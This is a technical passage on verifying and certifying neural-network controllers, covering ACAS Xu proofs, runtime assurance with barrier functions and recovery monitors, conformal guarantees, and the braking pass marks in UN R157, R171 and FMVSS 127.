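ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for much avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early version of the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

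In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method of linear programming to ReLUs, and used it to check these networks against ten properties. One property requires that a network never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tried. It also proved several other properties and found a counterexample to one about which advisories may follow a weak left turn. No one had previously proved such properties for practical networks of that size.

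But each of these properties concerns one decision. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of decisions, each changing the geometry that the next network receives. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined such sequences in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the state space into small cells and worked backwards from those where the aircraft have collided to find every cell from which the networks' advice could lead there. They found collisions even under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Because dividing the state space into cells changes the system slightly, they replayed these cases with the original networks, and the aircraft collided there as well.

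The two results are compatible. Reluplex's proofs remain correct, but nobody had shown that a controller with those ten properties avoids collisions. The properties came from engineers' sense of what good advice looks like, and a controller can satisfy every property on such a list and still collide. Proofs about single decisions establish that a trajectory is safe only when someone has shown that the proved properties are sufficient. In the braking example, the barrier function shows that braking at 6 m/s² or more on the curve ensures the car never hits the lorry. Proofs of local robustness likewise do not establish where the car ends up.

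### Deriving the network's requirement from a safe envelope

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that systematically produces the right single-decision property. It starts from a control envelope that has already been proved safe. The envelope here is a rule that lists all the commands allowed in each state.

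In their cruise-control example, the rule always allows full braking. It allows holding the relative speed constant, or some other acceleration, only if the gap and closing speed satisfy stated inequalities. A proof in differential dynamic logic, the logic that Mitsch favours for requirements about time, shows that any controller obeying the rule keeps the gap above zero forever. The proof supplies an invariant, a region of states that such a controller never leaves. A further tool, ModelPlex, turns the rule into a formula that says whether a proposed command is allowed in the current state. The specification for the network is then

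$$\text{state in the invariant} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network's command satisfies the formula.}$$

This condition involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so a network verifier can check it without simulating any traffic. If the check succeeds, a theorem in the paper extends the safety proof from the rule to the network. The guarantee has no time limit, whereas a proof covering only five seconds would be of little use for a cruise control.

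The formula is difficult to verify because it contains squares and products, and ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second algorithm, Mosaic, encloses the curves between straight lines, passes the linear pieces to an existing verifier, and then tests whether each reported violation is real or comes from the approximation. In the aircraft study, a naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion pieces, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

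That study concerned VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents. It switches between networks of 270 ReLUs according to the previous advisory. Leaving aside "clear of conflict" advice, Teuber and colleagues proved two of eight networks safe for an intruder in level flight, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of violating inputs. In one case, the network advises a climb and then reverses the advice, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, the two networks that had been proved safe for level flight were also unsafe.

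They also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. The network performed very well on average, and only verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts made it fail.

VerSAILLE requires an envelope that has already been proven. Years of earlier work had supplied one for collision avoidance and cruise control. A team with a new kind of robot would first have to search for an envelope, just as it would have to search for a barrier certificate.

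### How large a system the tools can handle

The yearly competition for verifying networks in isolation is larger, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but each of its 18 problems covers changes to a single picture. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters. The two benchmarks closest to certification use much smaller networks. One, on certificate functions that are themselves networks, has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and up to six inputs. The other, on the stability of a simplified quadrotor, has 275 parameters. Its designers also replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to an approximation of the plant.

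When the proof must also cover the plant, the physical system being controlled, verification is limited to even smaller networks. None of the controllers in the closed-loop competition has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The organisers reused the twelve problems from 2025, and the set of solved cases hardly changed.

| Problem | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
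| Cruise control, 5 s | Four tools proved it, in at most 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables, 5 s | CORA needed 33 s. CROWN-Reach split the start into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach failed |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, 10 s | CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | Unsolved. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds |
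| VerticalCAS, 10 s | Proved from some starting descent rates, refuted from others |

JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe from a starting box 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume. A certificate covering so few starting states would not be useful in service. In the VerticalCAS problem, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends towards it. When the pilot responded in the least helpful way permitted, the tools proved the network safe at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 22.5. With an average response, the network was also safe at 22.5.

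How the network was trained can matter more than the choice of tool. For a robot driving around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying the docking problem to its curved safety condition, while the plant and controller are fairly simple. In 2026 the network competition adopted a specification language that can express such conditions, and its new benchmarks include a nonlinear cruise-control problem.

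A proof also depends on the verifier being right. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Until the organisers tightened them for 2026, the rules tolerated small numerical errors in counterexamples, so two tools could in principle both score when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Ladner and colleagues point out that many tools treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while a computer runs it with rounded ones, and that results very close to a limit can still change with the software version. For a certificate, requiring a margin larger than the rounding error avoids most of this problem.

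### Certificates from ranked test runs

When a network is too large for any of these methods, engineers can settle for a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one without a model of the plant or the network. Suppose testers make 99 full stops from 30 m/s, on roads and days drawn at random, and record each stopping distance. If the 95th shortest distance is 62 m, the next stop will take at most 62 m with a probability of at least 95%.

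In general, with $n$ runs, scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ (higher is worse) and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the certificate is the score at rank $k$:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil, \qquad P\big(s_{n+1} \le s_{(k)}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If the new run comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% probability of landing in the first 95. Under the formula, a 95% claim requires at least 19 runs, and a 99.9% claim requires at least 999.

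The future run must be exchangeable with the test runs, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. This condition fails if the tests were on dry roads and the future run is on a wet one, or if the car approaches faster than it did in the tests. Retraining the network on its worst test runs also breaks it, because the old scores then belong to a different controller. The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the testers might have drawn. In about one set in 40, the runs go so well by chance that the true rate of stopping within the certified distance is below 90%. Binomial bounds, which count passes instead of ranking scores, account for that uncertainty explicitly. The 95% applies to a single future run, so a car that makes 1,000 such stops can be expected to exceed the 62 m about 50 times.

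*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with reachability for a simple model of a steered car. The method first computes a chain of sets along a planned path. From any state in one set, some permitted command leads into the next, whatever the disturbance. The method then trains a network to steer towards the middle of each following set. The sets guarantee that a safe command exists, but training only makes the network likely to output one, so the paper uses conformal prediction to certify the network's actual behaviour. Two of the tools in the 2026 network competition also offer conformal methods for problems that their exact methods cannot handle.

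### A certified drone outside its certificate

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated 1.5 kg quadrotor to examine what happens just outside a certificate's assumptions. Ten times a second, the network picks one of 81 conventional feedback controllers, some gentler and some more aggressive, instead of commanding the rotors directly.

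All 81 share a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that shrinks as the drone settles, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy. If $z$ is the vector of errors in position, speed and so on, and controller $i$ makes the errors evolve as $\dot z = A_i z$, the designers need one positive definite matrix $P$, and one such $Q$, with

$$A_i^\top P + P A_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Then $V = z^\top P z$ falls whichever controller is active. With a smooth enough planned path, the error stays within a fixed bound even if the network chooses at random, so nobody has to verify the network. The proof assumes an exact model of the drone, no delay and rotors that never reach their limits. In 700 simulated flights that met these conditions, many starting near the edge of the certified set, the drone never left the set.

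For comparison, the researchers trained a second network on 81 controllers with a wider range of aggressiveness. Each controller is stable by itself, but the same calculation found no shared $P$. They then ran flights that violated the assumptions. The table gives the share of flights that stayed physically safe, followed by the share that reached the target in time.

| Condition | Certified set, network chooses | Certified set, one fixed controller | Uncertified set, network chooses |
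|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and rotor strength | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensor readings 60 ms late | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Wind, noise, delay and wrong model together | 100% / 12.5% | 100% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

The certified and uncertified networks were equally safe under the modelled conditions, so both would have passed a test under those conditions. A delay of 60 ms separated them almost completely. Wind separated them less, as every policy stayed safe in winds up to 3 m/s, although none arrived in time at 3 m/s.

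The comparison does not establish that the drone survived a 60 ms delay because its controller was certified. The uncertified set included more aggressive controllers, and aggressive feedback generally tolerates less delay, so the certified controllers' milder settings may have saved the drone. The test for physical safety was also looser than the certified bound, since it allowed tilts of up to 60 degrees and 6 m of sideways drift. Tsai and colleagues treat the results as observations that do not extend the proof. When they raised the delay to 100 ms, no policy stayed safe, certified or not. The certificate's equations do not include delay, so the researchers could find the point of failure only by simulation.

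## Enforcing the envelope while the system runs

Many networks are too large for the proofs in the last section. Runtime assurance avoids having to verify them, because a trusted monitor checks each command before it reaches the plant.

### Monitor, backup and switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design, called the Simplex architecture. An untrusted primary controller, here the braking network, proposes a command, and a verified backup controller computes a safe alternative. A monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the proposed command, and a switch sends one of the two commands to the plant.

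Suppose the backup brakes at 6 m/s² and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the backup needs 33.3 m to stop. If the gap is 36 m and the network commands constant speed, the gap one step later will be 34 m, which is enough, so the command passes. At 34 m, the same command would leave only 32 m, so the monitor rejects it and the backup brakes. One step later, the car is moving at 19.4 m/s with a gap of 32.0 m, and it needs 31.4 m to stop.

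The car starts in a state from which the backup can stop it. At each step, the switch passes the network's command only if the backup could also stop the car from the next state. Otherwise the backup acts, and each step of a successful stop leaves the car in a state from which the backup can finish the stop. So the backup can always stop the car, whatever the network commands.

This argument does not depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. A certifier has to examine the backup, the monitor, the switch and the model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the primary controller. A poor controller could leave a car safe but unpleasant to ride in, because the backup would brake every few seconds.

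For the car, the monitor can evaluate a formula. For a more complicated plant, it simulates the backup from the next state and checks that the manoeuvre ends safely, the same test that Kim and colleagues apply to their walking robot. The car's manoeuvre ends at a standstill, but an aeroplane's can end with it flying in a circle, since it cannot stop in the air. This kind of monitor also works with an unverified backup, such as a second neural network, because it checks every plan the backup proposes. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed.

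The designer also has to decide when the network regains control. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the network's command passes the check again, but this can make the brakes switch on and off repeatedly. In the example, the car keeps about 0.7 m to spare while it brakes. Below 6.7 m/s, it travels less than that in a tenth of a second at constant speed, so the network gets one step of control before the backup brakes hard again. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as a full stop.

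### Auto GCAS

Fighter aircraft already carry a runtime assurance system, although the untrusted controller is a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, overrides pilots who are about to fly into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

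The system has one manoeuvre on the F-16, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It continually projects the path of that manoeuvre over a digital terrain map and starts the manoeuvre when the path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground. Pilots learn the same recovery in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots more willing to trust the system.

Its developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To define interference, they ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from the results that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as interference, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch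 the system off.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can save an aircraft without examining whoever is flying it. But it relies on a competent pilot most of the time. It stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when one of its supporting systems has failed. If a network replaced the pilot, nobody could take over in those cases, so the monitor would have to cover them or the ODD would have to exclude them. A conscious pilot also rarely flies at the ground, whereas a poorly trained network might trigger its monitor many times an hour.

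### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to full braking is abrupt, and often a small correction would do. Control barrier functions provide one. A barrier certificate concerns one fixed controller, while a control barrier function $B$ requires only that in every permitted state some available command $u$ satisfies

$$\frac{dB}{dt}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha B(x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition allows $B$ to fall quickly deep inside the envelope, where $B$ is large, but not to fall at all on the boundary, where $B$ is zero, so the state cannot cross. Any controller that satisfies the condition therefore makes the envelope forward invariant.

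A safety filter then picks the permitted command closest to the network's:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dB}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x),$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. For most vehicles the condition is linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that an onboard computer can solve many times a second.

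For the car, take the barrier function from the last section, $B = d - v^2/12$, which relies on 6 m/s² of braking and assumes that the brakes act at once. Its rate of change under a deceleration $a$ was $v(a/6 - 1)$. The condition becomes

$$a \;\ge\; 6\left(1 - \frac{\alpha B}{v}\right).$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, and the network commands a gentle 2 m/s². Then $B = 40 - 33.3 = 6.7$ m. With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the car must brake at $6(1 - 6.7/20) = 4$ m/s² or more. The closest permitted command to 2 is 4, so the filter sends 4. The same calculation at other distances gives:

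| Gap at 20 m/s | $B$ | Least braking allowed | Command sent if the network commands 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | none | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

When there is one command to adjust, the program only takes the larger of two numbers. It becomes useful when the network also steers, because it then finds the smallest combined change to braking and steering.

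The choice of $B$ matters more than the optimisation. The gap $d$ does not work as $B$, because its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the braking command that the filter needs to adjust.

### Limited actuators

The program has a solution only if the actuators can deliver what the condition requires. Suppose worn brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s². At a gap of 33.3 m the condition requires 6 m/s², so no available command satisfies it and the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer can fix this for the car by recomputing $B$ with the lower figure. For a drone with twelve state variables and limits on every rotor, nobody can write down the right $B$ from physics, and the methods of the last section would need far too large a grid.

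Backup control barrier functions construct the set while the system runs. As van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, finding a small set in which a system can stay is often much easier than finding a large one. For the drone, this might be a region around a stable hover. The designer chooses such a backup set, described by $h_b(x) \ge 0$, and a backup controller that respects the actuator limits. If $\phi_b(\tau, x)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds of backup control from $x$, and $h(x) \ge 0$ describes the safety limits, the enlarged safe set is

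$$\big\{x : h(\phi_b(\tau,x)) \ge 0 \text{ for all } \tau \in [0,T], \;\; h_b(\phi_b(T,x)) \ge 0\big\}.$$

The backup controller must be able to bring the system into the backup set within $T$ seconds without breaking a limit. At each step, the filter simulates the backup controller, computes how changing the current command would alter the predicted path, and keeps the path's margins from shrinking too fast. With suitable settings, the filter's optimization problem always has a solution, because the backup command satisfies its constraints.

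The horizon $T$ limits which states the filter accepts. For the car, the backup set could be the states in which it has stopped short of the lorry. Braking at 6 m/s² for three seconds removes 18 m/s, so a filter with a three-second horizon would reject any speed above 18 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear road ahead. A longer horizon admits more states, but needs more computing and a model that stays accurate for longer.

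### Certifying the recovery

All these filters intervene at the edge of the envelope, so they need a plant model that is accurate there. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are least reliable in that region, where tyres slide, surfaces vary and data are scarce. The paper instead certifies a trusted recovery mode, such as following a cautious line through a corner. An aggressive or learned controller may run unmodified as long as the recovery mode could still take over. Simplex and backup barrier functions already base the safety proof on a fallback controller. The paper adds a guaranteed rate of recovery and a method for timing the switch.

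The recovery mode has a reference trajectory $x_r(t)$, which the system would follow if it were already recovering. A weighted distance $L$ measures how far the actual state is from the reference, combining position, speed and the other variables. The designers have to prove beforehand that the recovery mode shrinks this distance at a rate of at least $\gamma$ throughout a recovery tube, which contains all states with $L \le r$. They also have to show that every state in the tube is safe and that recovery never demands more than the actuators can deliver. After a switch at time $\tau$ from anywhere in the tube,

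$$L(t) \le e^{-\gamma (t-\tau)} L(\tau).$$

The distance can only shrink, so the system cannot leave the tube. If gusts or model errors push the system away at a rate of up to $\bar d$, it stays in the tube as long as $\bar d \le \gamma r$, and it eventually settles to within $\bar d/\gamma$ of the reference. For example, with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, a steady push of 0.2 per second leaves a final error of at most 0.4. The guarantee no longer holds if the push exceeds 0.5 per second.

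The monitor times the switch by predicting when the deployed controller's path would leave the tube. That moment is the recovery deadline, and switching at any earlier point on the path is safe. The braking car has a similar deadline. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the lorry, it can hold its speed for 1.33 seconds before the gap shrinks to 33.3 m. If handing over control takes half a second, the handover has to start within 0.83 seconds.

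Switching at the last moment is not always best. The monitor scores each earlier time by how far the system is from the reference, how sharply the command would jump, and how much recovery would help compared with carrying on. For a very brief recovery, the last quantity is proportional to

$$G = \nabla V \cdot (F_{\text{rec}} - F_{\text{new}}), \qquad V = \tfrac{1}{2}L^2,$$

where $F_{\text{rec}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ describe how the state moves under the recovery mode and the deployed controller. A negative $G$ means that recovery would bring the system closer to the reference than continuing would. A poor choice of time makes the handover rougher but does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the switch comes before the deadline.

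Predictions can be wrong, so the monitor also checks the measured state at every update. It allows the deployed controller another $s$ seconds only if

$$V + s\dot V + \tfrac{1}{2}Cs^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}r^2,$$

where $C$ bounds how sharply the trend in $V$ can change. Berrueta and colleagues write that the deployed controller needs no modelling, which is slightly too strong. The bound $C$ is a claim about that controller, and a network whose commands jump between updates could violate it.

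They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle of uncertain size. The obstacle's half-widths were between 0.66 and 0.80 m, but the deployed controller planned for a ball of radius 0.30 m, while the recovery mode planned for 0.80 m. In 20 trials with wind gusts, the drone never hit the obstacle. In seven, it reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch and recovered. A standard barrier function filter collided in all 20 trials, but the researchers had given it the 0.30 m ball as the obstacle. Its failures show that a filter protects only the set its designer specifies, and are weak evidence of how the two methods compare. A backup barrier function filter, which had the correct 0.80 m bound, also had no collisions.

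The second test used a full-size IndyNXT racing car on a road course in the rain, at up to 20 m/s. The deployed mode followed an aggressive racing line and the recovery mode a conservative one. The tube limited how far the car could be from the conservative line (1.41 m if it was not drifting sideways) and how fast it could drift (0.82 m/s if it was on the line). In 30 minutes the system made eight recoveries. In one, the monitor forecast a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch to the recovery mode for 0.75 seconds ahead. The sum of the car's distance from the conservative line in metres and its drift in metres per second was 0.25 to 0.80 just before the eight switches and below 0.09 after recovery.

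Eight successes on a wet track are encouraging but limited evidence. In the recovery just described, the error peaked below 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, which is less than half of the tube's limit on $V$, so the recovery did not test the tube's edge. Berrueta and colleagues report no laps without the monitor, so we don't know how many of the eight corners would have ended off the track without it. The proof was also weaker than for the drone. Interval arithmetic over 351,654 small regions had verified the drone's tubes, whereas the car relied on a recovery controller designed to contract and on an approximate onboard test. The deployed controller was conventional in both experiments, although the theory also allows a neural network.

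### Wrong models and wrong measurements

Moving the proof to the backup reduces the dependence on a model but doesn't remove it. If the road is more slippery than the designer assumed, the car will still hit the lorry, even if the filter commands full braking exactly at the boundary of the envelope. Robust versions require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound, but someone has to choose that bound, and a cautious choice shrinks the envelope.

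Another monitor can check whether a certificate still fits the plant. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), by Emily Yu, Đorđe Žikelić and Thomas Henzinger, applies this check to certificates that are neural networks. Their monitor uses successive observed states to estimate how fast $B$ is changing, and reports a violation if $B$ falls faster than the certificate permits. It can do this before the system reaches an unsafe state, but it needs at least one new observation to estimate the rate.

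*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a statistical test to the same problem. The test keeps its stated false-alarm rate however long the monitor runs, which matters because a robot repeats the check at every step. It needs no model of the plant, and evaluating the barrier for a robot arm took 0.42 milliseconds per step. No fault-free run raised an alarm. With the monitor and its protective stop disabled, the arm left its safe set in 83 of 180 runs with faults, so many of the faults were dangerous enough to justify an alarm.

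Measurement error needs a different remedy, because it can make a filter with a perfect model start its prediction from the wrong state. Suppose the car's sensors report 40 m and 20 m/s but may be wrong by 2 m and 1 m/s. The filter has to allow for the worst case of 38 m and 21 m/s, which cuts $B$ from 6.7 to 1.25 m and raises the minimum braking from 4.0 to 5.6 m/s². For backup filters, van Wijk and colleagues surround the predicted path with a band wide enough to contain the true one, and require the entire band to be safe. Their guarantee holds only if the estimation error has a known bound. It also leaves out disturbances to the plant, which they had treated in separate work that assumed perfect measurements.

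### Late alarms and unsafe backups

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The study restarts failed runs from earlier moments and tries both letting the network continue and running a scripted recovery. In 34 of 66 failures, at least one of these options met the study's criterion for a recoverable run at some tested moment. The alarms often came after the last recoverable moment.

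Intervening can also make things worse. When the researchers added noise to the robot's movements, letting the controller continue met the criterion in 50 of 51 failed runs, while the scripted recovery met it in 43. With more noise, the figures were 51 and 41 out of 87. In some of those runs, a monitor that triggered the script would have interrupted a controller that had a better chance of recovering by itself. Runtime assurance avoids this only when there is proof that the backup works from the current state, and a scripted recovery has no such proof.

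Even a backup that has been proved safe may be safe only with respect to the limits in its model. Full braking keeps the car away from the lorry ahead, but the formula for $B$ does not include the van close behind. If a robot arm has trapped someone's hand against a bench, locking its joints on an alarm keeps the hand trapped. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related problem in aircraft with separate monitors for the ground and for a no-fly boundary. If both raise an alarm at once, the system may climb away from the ground and cross the boundary. Combining the monitors lets the system choose a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but development costs much more.

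### The cost in performance

A filter also acts when nothing is wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, the car's filter starts to require some braking 53 m from the lorry, although the backup could wait until 33 m. A network that planned to brake at 45 m would have stopped in time without help. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 delays the first intervention to 43 m, but the braking then builds up more suddenly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for networks that predict the results of actions, argues that a system that often stops needlessly has not resolved the conflict between safety and usefulness. It recommends reporting false alarms, delays and completed tasks alongside safety margins.

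Berrueta and colleagues reply that a system should switch once instead of blending commands. In their quadrotor trials, the drone reached its goal in 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds with the backup barrier function filter. The tube kept the drone within 8 cm of where the recovery plan would have put it at each moment, so avoiding blended commands probably accounted for much of the time saved, and flying aggressively for less. The faster drone also passed closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of 15 cm instead of 23 cm.

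A larger tube would give the deployed controller more freedom. For a system with two state variables, where the exact recoverable set is known, Berrueta and colleagues enlarged the tube step by step until it covered 83% of that set. The enlarged tube was 32% larger than the set from a backup filter with a horizon of 1.25 seconds, but extending the filter's horizon to 2.3 seconds made its set as large as the tube. They have not shown that enlarging the tube works as effectively for a plant with many variables.

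Their guarantee also covers only one switch, after which the system stays in its slower recovery mode. Returning to the faster controller requires a separate proof, since a system that keeps switching back and forth might never finish its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) gives such a proof for tasks with a goal to reach. The learned controller regains control only after recovery has made more measured progress than the next rejected command could undo, so each cycle ends closer to the goal and the number of switches is finite.

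## How fixed pass marks are set and what a pass proves

Car regulators rely mostly on track tests, in which they drive a car at a target and see whether it stops. Such a test has five parts: the cases, the number of repetitions, the quantity measured, the pass mark and the consequence of failing. For the braking network, a regulator might specify approaches to a parked lorry at 10, 20 and 30 m/s, run each five times, record whether the car touches the lorry, pass only cars that never touch it, and ban the rest from sale.

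### A careful driver as the standard

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does the driving within set limits, at up to 130 km/h. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, bases the pass mark on what a competent and careful human driver could avoid. In the January 2023 text, if a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

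where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in m/s and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed. The gap is the one at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives a required gap of $0.35\,v_{\text{rel}} + v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$. This is the formula for the recoverable set again, with a delay of 0.35 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and the closing speed in place of the car's own speed. A car at 30 m/s has to cope with a car at 20 m/s that cuts in 11.8 m ahead, and with one at 10 m/s that cuts in 40.3 m ahead. The duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

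An annex describes the human driver with two models. The first driver notices the other car once its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 m/s, this driver needs about 55 m from the moment of noticing. Adding the 14.4 m that the car closes during the 0.72 seconds of visible movement to the formula's 40.3 m gives almost the same distance. The second driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, but never harder than 6 m/s². UNECE lets authorities use either model as guidance, and the two can give different answers about whether a particular crash was avoidable.

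The pass mark is the same for every manufacturer, but the approval authority chooses the speeds and gaps for the tests. It must include any cut-ins classed under the first model as difficult (more than 5 m/s² of braking) or unavoidable (more than 7.6 m/s²). In an unavoidable case, the system is allowed to crash as long as it does not unreasonably change its control strategy. The tests also check that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

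### A mark that the manufacturer declares

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to driver assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. The manufacturer declares the highest speed at which its system can avoid a collision in each of several situations, and the authority checks the declaration. Some of the basic tests are:

| Situation | Car under test | Target |
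|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | Declared speed | At most 0.5 m off centre |
| Slower car ahead | 50 km/h faster than the target | Moving steadily in the same lane |
| Cut-in, type 1 | 50 km/h | 10 km/h, with no time left before impact once it is in the lane |
| Cut-in, type 2 | 120 km/h | 70 km/h, with 1.5 s left once it is in the lane |
| Lead car swerves away | 70 km/h | Stationary car, revealed when the lead car is 3 s from hitting it |
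| Pedestrian crossing | Declared speed | 5 km/h |
| Bicycle crossing | Declared speed | 15 km/h |

In the second type of cut-in, the gap is 20.8 m when the other car finishes its lane change. A system that waited until then to brake would need to decelerate at 4.6 m/s² to match the other car's speed. The first type leaves too little room to wait, so the system must respond while the other car is still changing lanes.

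The authority runs each basic test at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, it repeats the test once, and two good runs count as a pass. It then runs extended tests that vary the type of target, its position and the speeds. The criterion for these is looser, because the system only has to avoid changing its control strategy unreasonably.

Passes under this regulation are hard to compare. One manufacturer might declare that its system can stop for a stationary car from 60 km/h and another from 120 km/h, and both can pass if they also meet the general requirements. The advantage is that each manufacturer has to state where its system stops working.

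### No contact

The US rule for automatic emergency braking comes closest to a pure fixed threshold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, for cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a vehicle must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. When a crash is imminent, it must also apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, but it does not have to prevent the crash at the highest of these speeds.

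BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that, to pass the tests with a vehicle ahead, a car must avoid contact in all of them. The system must avoid a stopped car on its own at up to 80 km/h. In tests between 70 and 100 km/h, the tester also presses the brake pedal, and the system adds the rest of the braking needed. Two further tests check that the car does not brake for a steel plate on the road or for the gap between two parked cars.

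US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and may not sell one they cannot certify. In the notice quoted by Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that the current timetable for automatic emergency braking could block sales in this way. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* treats the change as settled and the title of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, gives the same impression. The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026),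 systems had trouble at high speeds and in low light.

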